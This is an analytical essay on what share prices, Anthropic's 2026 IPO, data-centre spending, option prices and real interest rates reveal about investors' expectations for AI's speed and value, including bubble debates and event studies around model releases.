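It was much harder to bet against Anthropic. Nobody could sell its shares short in any normal way before it went public. At the IPO it sold the public only about 7% of its outstanding shares, and existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for several months after a listing, so pessimists had relatively few shares to borrow. Anthropic had also set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). On Harrison and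 Kreps's account, the price of a share like this should face downward pressure when insiders can sell, and Anthropic's share price in 2027 will be a useful test of that.

### Why private prices can be worse

Private funding rounds have all these problems and some of their own. Gornall and Strebulaev found that post-money valuations averaged 48% above fair value because new investors received special protections. A company can also choose its buyers. If twenty funds value a startup and it sells to the two with the highest valuations, the price will be above the average valuation, even if the twenty are right on average.

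Some investors pay more for shares than they think the shares are worth because the deal benefits them in other ways. Suppose a chip supplier pays $10 billion for 1% of an AI developer that it believes is worth $800 billion, so by its own estimate it gets shares worth $8 billion. If the developer then spends the $10 billion on the supplier's chips, at a gross margin of 75%, the supplier makes $7.5 billion of gross profit. It comes out $5.5 billion ahead if the developer wouldn't have bought the chips otherwise. The press would report a valuation of $1 trillion, which is $200 billion more than the supplier thinks the developer is worth.

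A supplier has less reason to overpay for a developer's shares if the developer would have bought its chips anyway. A fast-growing developer short of computing capacity probably would have. The price is also more trustworthy when buyers with nothing to sell to the developer pay the same amount. The seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately at the time of its IPO, some of them suppliers, paid about the same $83 as public investors.

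### Anthropic goes from $380 billion to the stock market

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in its last private round, and by August its backers were talking about $2 trillion. Valuations mostly didn't run far ahead of sales, which suggests that the distortions of private rounds don't explain much of this rise. Anthropic put its run rate at $14 billion when it announced the February round.

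| 2026 | Valuation, with promised shares | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February round | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| Last private round | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |
| IPO price | $1.5tn | $68bn | 22 |
| 19 November close | $1.75tn | $68bn | 26 |
| 20 November close | $1.6tn | $68bn | 24 |
| 1 December | About $2tn | $68bn | 29 |

The valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the IPO price while revenue grew almost fivefold, but this doesn't show that any of the prices was right. Investors who had expected such growth in February would have paid for much of it then, so either sales exceeded their expectations or they were extrapolating from each new figure. Growth had also slowed by the third quarter, so paying a similar multiple of revenue implied more optimism about later growth.

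The public price is also a poor check on how much the protections in the last private round were worth. Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones at an IPO, which ends the protections. Anthropic's IPO valuation was about 55% above its $965 billion private valuation, but that rise doesn't rule out that the protections had inflated the private price. If Anthropic's ordinary shares had been overvalued by 48%, the average in Gornall and Strebulaev's sample, they would have been worth $652 billion in the private round and would have risen 129% by the IPO. Comparing the two kinds of share on the same date is a better check. As Kurz and colleagues point out, US companies value ordinary shares separately for tax purposes, so the same company can have two quite different valuations at once.

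The $2 trillion valuation had been discussed, but nobody had bought shares at that price. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, described Anthropic's first-day close of $1.3 trillion as far below that original expectation. But the $1.3 trillion counts only outstanding shares. Including promised shares, the first close was about 13% below $2 trillion, and the IPO price was about 25% below. AI shares generally had fallen since October, which could explain gaps of that size without any change in opinion about Anthropic itself.

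IPO prices aren't market forecasts either, because the company and its banks set them before trading starts, usually low enough to be sure of selling every share. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, a gain of 17%. The average first-day gain for US companies over recent decades has been a little under 20%, according to data collected by Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which would have brought in about $14 billion more at the closing price.

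Anthropic's first hours of trading show how little investors agreed on its value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and were near $97 about half an hour later. They reached $115.10 at one point that day. The next day they fell 8.5% to $88.91, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%. The drop from the high to that close cut Anthropic's market value by over $450 billion, more than its entire valuation in February. Anthropic had published a long prospectus weeks earlier, and investors learned almost nothing new about its business in those two days.

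### The bubble dispute

In economics, a bubble is the part of a price that expected cash flows don't justify and that buyers pay only because they expect to resell. Wang and Chen write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of the cash flows and B is the bubble. Because B produces no cash, people will hold it only if they expect it to grow at the rate of return they require.

If a bubble might burst, it has to grow faster while it lasts. Suppose investors require 10% a year and think there is a 20% chance each year that B will vanish. B must then grow by 37.5% in every year that it survives, since 1.375 × 0.8 = 1.10. A $1 trillion bubble that survived for five years would be worth $4.9 trillion. Such a bubble would eventually outgrow the economy, so investors who thought far enough ahead shouldn't have bought into it. This is why many economists think bubbles occur only when some investors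 are mistaken or disagree as Ann and Ben do.

As evidence of a bubble in AI shares, Wang and Chen point to spending that had run ahead of sales. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital expenditure would be $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion by 2031. They add that private funding had gone mostly to a few companies, and that many businesses were trying AI without yet making much money from it. Against a bubble, they cite Nvidia's large profits, experiments in which AI made workers more productive, and shortages of chips and electricity that could keep margins high for some time. They conclude that the boom was a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. To them, chip makers with large profits looked well supported, and private model developers looked riskier.

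Their paper, from May 2026, reviews other people's evidence and reports no new measurements. Later events didn't fit the division neatly. Nvidia lost almost half its value between October and December, while Anthropic's shares sold to the public for more than private investors had paid. Wang and Chen could still be right, since a company can fall because its prospects worsen, and Anthropic may still be overpriced. Neither a crash nor a successful IPO is enough to show whether there was a bubble. Research they cite found that a crash is more likely after a sharp rise in an industry's shares, but average later returns aren't necessarily lower. If so, buyers at such times take more risk without overpaying on average.

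The best evidence against a bubble in Nvidia's shares is that by December they cost only about 13 times annual profit. The company paid out $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter. At that rate, someone who bought the whole company at the 4 December price would receive 3.4% of the purchase price a year. If the payments grew by 6.6% a year, the buyer would earn 10% a year without ever needing to resell.

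However, a low price relative to profit is less reassuring if the profit depends on high share prices elsewhere. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its IPO and the private share sale alongside it, and a good part of the money AI developers raise this way ends up with chip makers. If investors became unwilling to fund AI developers, Nvidia's profit would fall along with its share price, and its shares would turn out not to have been as cheap as they looked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan, but OpenAI had cut its fundraising target by a third weeks earlier.

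A bubble in Anthropic is harder to rule out. The company makes a loss and pays nothing to its shareholders, so they can profit only from possible earnings in the 2030s or from selling to someone else first. Buyers who believe in those earnings pay the same price as buyers who plan to sell within a month. They differ in how long they hold their shares, so records of who sells once insiders are free to sell should show more about Anthropic's investors than its first two weeks of prices.

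## What do share prices say about how fast AI will arrive?

Even if a share price were exactly what investors expected on average, it would reveal little about how fast they expect AI to progress, because investors with very different expectations can agree on a price. To see why, write the price as a sum over scenarios:

P = π₁s₁V₁ + π₂s₂V₂ + π₃s₃V₃ + …

Each term describes one possible future. π is the probability investors assign to it, V is the present value of all the benefits the company's AI would bring in that future, and s is the share of those benefits that shareholders keep. Faster arrival raises V, because benefits that come sooner are worth more today. But larger benefits also raise V, and investors may expect s to be smaller if AI arrives fast.

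Suppose a company's AI brings benefits of $100 billion in the first year, rising by $100 billion a year to $1 trillion in the tenth year and staying there. At a 10% discount rate, these benefits are worth $6.76 trillion today. If shareholders keep 20% of them, the company is worth $1.35 trillion.

Suppose instead that the AI brings no benefits for ten years and then $3.5 trillion a year from the eleventh year on. These benefits are worth $13.5 trillion today. Shareholders have a 50% chance of getting nothing, because of a rival, a government or a catastrophe, and otherwise they get 20% of the benefits. The company is again worth $1.35 trillion.

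Investors would pay the same price whether they were certain of the steady rise, certain of the jump, or thought both were possible. The price can also stay the same while investors change their minds. If they expected the jump five years earlier, the company's value would rise by 61%, but it would return to $1.35 trillion if they also raised their estimate of the chance of getting nothing from 50% to 69%.

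A company's accounts can help distinguish the steady rise from the jump. With the steady rise, shareholders receive $20 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the fifth, while with the jump they receive nothing for ten years. By December 2026, Nvidia's existing profit was high enough to justify its share price if it grew at 2% a year, without any jump. On Peterson's assumptions, about three quarters of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation came from cash flows after year ten, which either case could produce.

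The example also uses the same discount rate for both futures. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that advanced AI could raise the discount rate as well as profits, so its effect on share prices is unclear. If the rate rose from 10% to 13% in the steady case, the benefits would have to be 43% larger to justify the same price.

### Why a fast takeoff might pay shareholders little

Competition can reduce shareholders' share of the value AI creates even while AI improves quickly. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had cost little to train, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The release was a sign of AI progress, but investors feared that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

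OpenAI once capped its investors' and employees' returns by contract. Under the terms it set when it created its for-profit arm in 2019, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the rest would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however valuable the company became. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than the caps would let investors and employees receive, so s would have been smallest in the futures where V was largest.

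In 2025 OpenAI decided to replace its caps on investors' profits with ordinary shares, which gave investors a claim on unlimited profits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in a letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* that the caps had made sense when "one dominant AGI effort" looked likely, but not with many strong AGI companies.

Governments might also take some of the profits. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026) describes a Washington workshop where economists and policy experts discussed an imagined 2030 in which growth had nearly doubled, underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%, and politicians were openly debating taxes on AI firms. Pressure for such taxes would probably be strongest if AI profits were enormous and many people had lost their jobs. A government might also seize a company whose AI had become a military asset.

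Extinction and bankruptcy would both make a company's shares worthless, so nobody can tell from the price which of the two investors fear. Chen's later paper, *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but cuts the typical household's by 25%, so households want AI shares as insurance. If the leap has a 0.5% chance each year and carries no risk of extinction, AI shares in the model cost about 15.5 times their dividends and other shares about 11 times. Extinction risk narrows that gap, and at high levels it lowers the price of AI shares too. A modest premium on AI shares could therefore mean that investors think a leap is unlikely, or that they think it is more likely but might kill them.

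Finally, money might matter less once AGI exists. In its operating agreement, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI advised investors to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could be sure what money would be for after AGI. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that the warning also appeared on OpenAI's website. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors kept buying, so the wording is weak evidence of what anyone believed.

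The prospect of AI making people much richer could affect share prices even if money remained useful. If AI made everyone ten times richer, an extra dollar might be worth only a tenth as much. Someone who expected that would pay no more today for a share that would pay $10,000 in that future than for one that would pay $1,000 in an equally likely ordinary future.

For all these reasons, share prices are lower than they would be if shareholders could count on benefiting from a fast takeoff. A low price is therefore weak evidence that investors expect slow progress, while a high price is somewhat better evidence that they expect AI to matter, but only in futures where they expect to profit.

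### What spending on data centres implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, tried to infer future growth mainly from what companies spend on AI. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72. They collected the capital expenditure of the five companies that do most of the building:

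| $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, and most of the 2026 figures from their own forecasts. None of the companies had given formal guidance for 2027, so the Wachters estimated that year's figures from signed contracts, leases and supply agreements. The totals cover worldwide spending, including on things like Amazon's warehouses.

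Spending on data-centre equipment is also better evidence about timing than a share price is, because the equipment wears out quickly. The Wachters assume that it loses 25% of its value a year and that investors require a 15% return. Equipment that costs $100 then has to earn $40 in the first year, $30 in the second and $22.50 in the third. About 82% of its value comes from the first four years. Equipment spending in 2026 is therefore mostly a bet on sales before 2031, whereas most of OpenAI's valuation depends on the late 2030s and beyond.

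In the Wachters' model, the economy has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, and the AI sector's output depends on its productivity and its capital, meaning its data centres and equipment:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

In the model, Y is output, z is productivity and K is capital. Productivity stays flat except for rare booms, each of which multiplies z by the same factor, m. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the required return. After a boom they want m times as much capital, so their spending shows how large a boom they think has happened.

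The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the 25% that wore out, they owned about $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they are due to spend a total of $2,452 billion. The Wachters assume that the companies expand to their new target in the first year and replace worn-out capital for the next three. Then:

m = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25)/(1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

On these numbers, $155 billion goes to replacing what wears out in the first year, about $1.05 trillion to the expansion, and $1.25 trillion to replacing what wears out over the next three years. The required return doesn't affect m, because it's the same before and after the boom.

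Much of this spending hadn't happened when the Wachters wrote. If the companies spent only $755 billion in 2027, the same as their forecast for 2026, m would be about 2.4. But Wachter and Wachter note in slides about the paper that most of the spending comes towards the end of the period, and that changing the timing assumption to put the expansion there would raise m to between 3.4 and 5.0. If companies are partly building for booms they expect later, though, m is too high. m also varies widely between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

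The managers' spending makes sense only if they expect the 2.7-fold boom, and they may be wrong. Each of the five companies may also be building as though it will win a market that can't have five winners. In the 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed at the time. The Wachters write that if the boom doesn't happen, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

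### Which results come from share prices?

The Wachters produce three forecasts for 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Chance | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58 points |

The 5 points of extra GDP are calculated from investment and come on top of ordinary growth. The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so growing to 2.7 times that size adds about 5% to GDP, or about 0.8 points of growth a year. Jessica Wachter compared that growth with the information technology boom of the 1990s. The calculation leaves out any benefit to the rest of the economy from cheaper AI, so it could be too low even if the managers are right.

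The figures of 20 and 58 points depend on a 50% chance of another equally large boom in each of 2029 and 2030. Neither investment nor share prices support that number. Jessica Wachter said on a call published in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026) that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip". Teddy Downey, the call's host, thought 30% might be more realistic. Lowering the chance from 50% to 30% reduces the average extra GDP across the three scenarios from about 26 points to about 16. Windfall Trust advised readers to treat the two larger scenarios as unlikely extremes, although the Wachters give them a combined chance of 75%.

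The Wachters use share prices only to estimate the chance of another boom after 2030, which they put at about 4% a year. They start from the price of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which was about 94 times its annual dividends in May 2026. Dividends alone therefore gave investors a return of 1.06% a year. If investors required a total return of about 8% a year, they must have expected dividends to grow by about 7% a year forever. A boom adds 1.69 times the AI sector's existing output, so a sector that grows only through booms needs a 4% chance of one each year to grow by 7% a year on average.

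The 8% is the sum, rounded up, of the 2.7% real interest rate on long-term government bonds and an assumed risk premium of 5%. The same share prices would imply a 2.7% chance of a boom each year with a 3% premium, and a 5.7% chance with an 8% premium. The Wachters calculate that the possibility of booms could raise the premium by about three percentage points.

They also apply dividend growth across the whole S&P 500 to the AI sector, although most companies in the index aren't AI companies. They attribute all of that growth to AI, though dividends would grow somewhat without it. And they leave out share buybacks, through which US companies pay shareholders at least as much as through dividends. If buybacks added 1.5 percentage points to the yield, the implied chance would fall to about 3%.

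Even if the 4% annual chance of a boom is right, we can infer little from it about how fast AI will arrive, because it is an average rate and doesn't specify when a boom will happen. At 4% a year, there is a 44% chance of no boom in the twenty years after 2030. The same average growth could also come from smaller booms that happen more often.

The model also shows how rapid growth could raise share prices only a little. It assumes that companies compete until their investments earn only the required return. If data centres earn only that, building more of them adds to GDP without making shareholders any richer than they expected. Jessica Wachter said the investment figures suggest the market is hard to monopolize, which she thought was perhaps not great for share prices.

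### What options add

An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. An option to buy at three times today's price pays only if the share more than triples by that date, so its price depends mostly on the chance of a very large gain. Option prices can therefore distinguish a company that will probably grow steadily from one that might suddenly become worth far more, even if their shares cost the same.

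Suppose the right to buy a share at $300 in two years costs $10, and the right to buy it at $310 costs $9.20. A trader who buys the $300 option and sells the $310 option pays 80 cents, and gets $10 if the share ends above $310 and nothing if it ends below $300. Ignoring interest, 80 cents is a fair price if the share has about an 8% chance of ending above $305. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that repeating this calculation across many strike prices gives a probability distribution for the future share price. IHS Markit, a financial data company, has used this method to estimate the odds that the S&P 500 would fall by 10% to 40% within a year.

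A single option price sets an upper limit on the chance of a large share price rise that the market has priced in. *Tail SP 500 Call Options* gives the example of an option to buy Microsoft shares at $640 by December 2027, about three years away at the time. The option cost $35 when the shares cost $446. If the share price tripled, the option would pay $698, or about 20 times its cost. The price therefore implied at most about a 5% chance of Microsoft tripling, because a 10% chance alone would have made the option worth about $70. The equivalent Nvidia options would pay about ten times their cost if Nvidia tripled within two years, so the limit for Nvidia was around 10%.

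*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that these odds are risk-neutral probabilities, the odds that would explain the prices if investors required no reward for risk, so they differ somewhat from what investors believe. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $300 or $60 in two years. If interest rates are zero, option prices would imply a 17% chance of $300. But if investors require a return of 10% a year, they must think the chance is about 25%. Option prices will therefore usually understate the chance of a large gain, though they would overstate it if people were buying AI shares as insurance.

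Another limit is that options on individual companies rarely run for more than about three years. Options on the S&P 500 run longer, but at the time of the Microsoft example, contracts for 2030 had just appeared and were hard to trade. A jump ten years away would show up in option prices only if investors expected to see evidence of it much sooner.

The prices of options that expire within a few days reflect only how far traders expect a share price to move in that time. In August 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing*, option prices implied that Nvidia's shares would move 5.4% in either direction after its results, compared with an average of 7.4% over the previous 12 quarters. The shares rose 8.7%. *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour* (Phillips, 2026) put the implied move before the November results at 8.5%, about twice the average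 for the previous eight reports. The shares closed 2.9% lower. Part of the uncertainty in November was about who would run the company, which has little to do with how fast AI will improve.

Option prices can also show how investors expect gains and losses to be divided among companies. By late May 2026, options that paid if the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index rose sharply had become more expensive, while those that paid if it fell sharply had become cheaper, according to *the singularity trade*, a post on Moontower, an options trader's blog. Option prices also implied that individual companies' shares would swing far more than the index, which happens when investors expect some companies' gains to offset others' losses. The post suggested that investors expected "a handful of companies" to "eat the rest". If they had mainly expected AI to enrich all companies or ruin all of them, the implied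 swings in the index should have been nearly as large as those in its members' shares. But these prices give little information about when any of this would happen.

*My simple AGI investment and insurance strategy* argues that traders are not thinking about AGI at all, so neither option prices nor Nvidia's share price reflects a view on it. It points out that Nvidia's shares have repeatedly risen after its results, as though investors were reacting to each quarter's sales without thinking about where the technology was going. Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that investors were too cautious, as Todd's 2024 calculation also turned out to be. But a run of good news can also happen by chance, and investors can think carefully about AI and still forecast it badly.

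### Chip makers and software companies

Comparing the share prices of different kinds of companies can reveal more than a single company's price. Changes in interest rates or investors' appetite for risk move most technology shares in the same direction, but the arrival of AI that replaces software should help the companies that supply the AI and hurt those that sell the software.

In early February 2026, a leading US software fund lost 12% between Monday and Thursday because of worries about AI, then regained 3.5% on Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Wild Stock Swings Keep Favorite Wall Street Option Trade Humming* (2026). Commentators linked the fall to new Anthropic tools for legal and other office work. Share prices overall had swung much less, so investors were worried about software companies rather than the whole economy.

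The fall is evidence that investors took seriously the possibility of AI replacing existing software. It is much weaker evidence about when they expected that to happen. Suppose a software company's profits grow at 5% a year, and investors discount them at 10%. A 12% fall in its price could mean any of these things:

| What investors might have come to believe | Change that explains a 12% fall |
|---|---|
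| AI might wipe out all profits after two years | 13% chance |
| AI might wipe out all profits after five years | 15% chance |
| AI might wipe out all profits after ten years | 19% chance |
| AI will make profits grow more slowly | 4.3% a year instead of 5% |

The case in the last row doesn't require a sudden change in AI. If the company's profits were shrinking, the price would depend more on the date, because more of the company's value would come from the next few years.

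Falling software share prices also don't show that AI will add much to total output, because much of what software companies lose may simply go to their customers and to AI developers.

### Share prices around model releases

An event study compares price movements around a type of news with movements at other times. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang did an early one on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that shares in companies whose workers did more tasks that generative AI could help with rose by about 5% relative to shares in companies whose workers did the fewest such tasks.

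Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied many more releases. They used records of 380 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026, cover only about 2% of worldwide use, and probably overrepresent developers. The researchers measured weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users, then calculated how closely each company's shares had moved with that growth.

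One study examined 29 releases by the leading AI developers and 36 other releases. In the five days around the leading developers' releases, the shares most exposed to AI use rose 1.7% more than the least exposed. After an adjustment for company size and other characteristics that usually affect returns, the gap was 0.9%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. The other releases had smaller effects.

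Over the whole sample, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 0.6% a week, or about 37% a year if that continued. Excluding the weeks of the leading developers' releases, the gap was still 0.34% a week. This could be a reward for risk, or investors could have kept raising their estimates of how much the exposed companies would gain from AI. A gap of 37% a year seems too large to be an ordinary reward for risk, so rising estimates probably explain much of it. However, the sample covers little more than two years of an AI boom, and a slump would probably have given a very different result.

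Borri and colleagues also estimated that this exposure was higher for jobs that involve a lot of persuading, teaching and other work with people, and lower for jobs that involve a lot of non-routine analysis. Investors seem to have expected AI to compete with analytical work and to help people who work with others, which fits the fall in software shares. Existing measures of which jobs AI can technically do explained less than 2% of the differences in exposure between occupations, so investors were either considering something those measures miss or judging the technology differently.

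These studies measure changes in investors' expectations, not the expectations themselves. An impressive new model would hardly move prices if investors already expected very fast progress, or if they thought the model was unimportant. A release can also change how profits are divided without changing beliefs about the speed of progress, as DeepSeek's did for Nvidia.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tested whether that division matters by comparing 23 releases of models anyone can download with 24 releases of models their developers keep private. Shares in AI-related US technology companies may have done worse around the downloadable releases, but the results were too noisy to be confident. He found a clearer difference in government bond yields, which moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release.

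## What do interest rates add to what share prices show?

Government bonds have an advantage over shares as evidence about AI, because their payments don't depend on which company succeeds. A share in an AI developer pays little if a rival builds a better model, if customers keep most of the gain, or if a government taxes away the profits. A US government bond that promises $1,000 in 2056 pays $1,000 in all of those cases. Its price today depends mainly on how much investors want money in 2056 compared with money now.

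A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it pays out. Part of the yield on an ordinary bond makes up for inflation. The US Treasury also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields are therefore close to real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

Hopes and fears about AI push share prices in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. Either one should raise real interest rates.

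### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a post in January 2023. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a few years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than now. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save. If many people expect either outcome, they will lend less and borrow more, and interest rates will rise until enough people are willing to lend.

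A standard formula combines these motives:

r = i + d + γg − ½γ²v

- r is the real interest rate.
- i is impatience, the rate at which people prefer having something now to having it a year later.
- d is the yearly chance of extinction, or of anything else that makes money useless.
- g is the expected growth of consumption.
- γ is risk aversion, which determines how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.
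- v is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more when they might end up poorer than they expect.

Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and γ at 1. With no uncertainty and no risk of extinction, the real rate is then 3% if growth is 2%, and 31% if growth is 30%, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to either rate. If γ were 2, the rates without extinction risk would be 5% and 61%.

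The uncertainty term is tiny in an ordinary economy. If growth varies by 2 points from year to year, the term lowers the rate by only 0.02 points when γ is 1. It matters much more when people don't know the long-run growth rate, because the error builds up every year. If a forecast of average annual growth over thirty years has a standard deviation of 3 points, the yield on a thirty-year bond falls by about 1.35 points. This helps explain why AI raises the risk-free rate by only about half a point in Wachter and Wachter's model, even though long-run growth averages about 7%.

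Suppose investors see a 50% chance that 30% growth starts now and a 50% chance of ordinary 2% growth. Average growth is 16%, so the formula without the uncertainty term gives a rate of 17%. But the thirty-year real rate would be only about 5.4%. With 30% growth, people would be more than 2,000 times richer when the bond paid out, so the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all of the bond's value therefore comes from the ordinary future. It sells for about half its usual price, which raises its yield by about 2.4 points. A 50% chance of extinction would also halve the price and raise the yield by the same amount.

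The thirty-year rate therefore depends mostly on the chance that by then people will be too rich to need the money, or dead. In Chow and colleagues' model, going from certainty that advanced AI would be safe to certainty that it would kill everyone raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Because the bond pays out at the end of its term, a gradual takeoff and a sudden one also have similar effects on its price if people are equally rich by 2056.

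### Do interest rates predict growth?

Chow and colleagues found that when real interest rates were higher, growth over the next ten to twenty years tended to be higher too. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Australia since 1995 and Canada since 1991. These bonds let them avoid the poor estimates of expected inflation that they blame for much of the confusion about real rates. The economist Tyler Cowen has a rule that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong".

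In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) added forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries to calculate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds existed. They found that real rates rose when forecasters raised their long-term growth estimates, and after bursts of valuable patents. This is better evidence than the first comparison, which covers only a few decades in four similar countries. Its ten-year periods overlap, so it contains only a handful of independent observations. Real rates and growth also both drifted down over those decades, possibly for unrelated reasons.

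Studies of individuals support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies don't show that a risk shared by everyone would raise interest rates, and nobody has a good historical case to test that on.

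### What rates implied in 2022 and 2026

The thirty-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues compared this with a model in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year:

| Chance of transformative AI | Thirty-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% by 2043 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 3.9% |
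| 45% by 2043 | 5.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 9.3% |
| 50% by 2027 | 15.8% |

The 45% row is close to a forecast Ajeya Cotra made in 2022. The model's rate for a world without transformative AI was already 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. They thought investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years.

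Real rates have since risen a lot. Thirty-year inflation-linked bonds sold at a yield of 2.973% on 20 August 2026, the highest auction yield since the Treasury resumed selling them in 2010, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Ten-year inflation-linked bonds had sold at 2.438% a month earlier. Ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December, so the ten-year real rate was still about 2.5% if investors expected inflation of about 2.5%.

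If investors gave AI no weight in 2022 and AI caused the whole 1.4-point rise in yields, the model implies a chance of a little over 20% that transformative AI will arrive by 2043. Bond prices give a similar answer. A thirty-year bond loses about a third of its price when its yield rises by 1.4 points, which would match a one-in-three chance that by 2056 people will be dead or far richer.

However, AI probably didn't cause most of the rise. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the US "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and after the start of the US-Iran war. In late July, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, said real yields were "materially higher" than 42 days before, according to DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026). Investors probably didn't change their expectations for the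 2040s that much in six weeks.

AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting explosive growth, because companies borrow heavily to build data centres. TipsWatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026) lists this borrowing among the causes of that summer's rise, along with government borrowing and global tensions. Halperin made the same point about company borrowing in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, when the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%. He called that rate the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what 30% growth would produce. He thought a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

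He was probably right about that. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to past data that predicted US growth of 2.6% a year from the ten-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. For the July 2026 rate, the same line predicts about 3.5%, which would be a good decade but well within the range of past ones. Thirty-year real yields were higher during the dot-com boom than at any time in 2026 up to August. They reached 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026).

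Comparing bonds of different lengths shows roughly when investors expect any change. In July 2026 the ten-year real yield was about 2.4% and the thirty-year about 3.05%, which implies a real rate of about 3.4% a year between 2036 and 2056. If investors had mostly expected AI to transform or end the world by the mid-2030s, that rate would have been far higher. But nobody knows to within a point or two what the rate would have been without AI, so we can't tell whether investors put the chance of transformative AI by 2056 at zero or one in three.

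### Bond yields around model releases

An event study partly avoids this problem, since ordinary influences on interest rates should be much the same around a model release as at other times. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

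Yields fell around the releases, although on the theory above they should have risen if the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later. They usually began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had the models.

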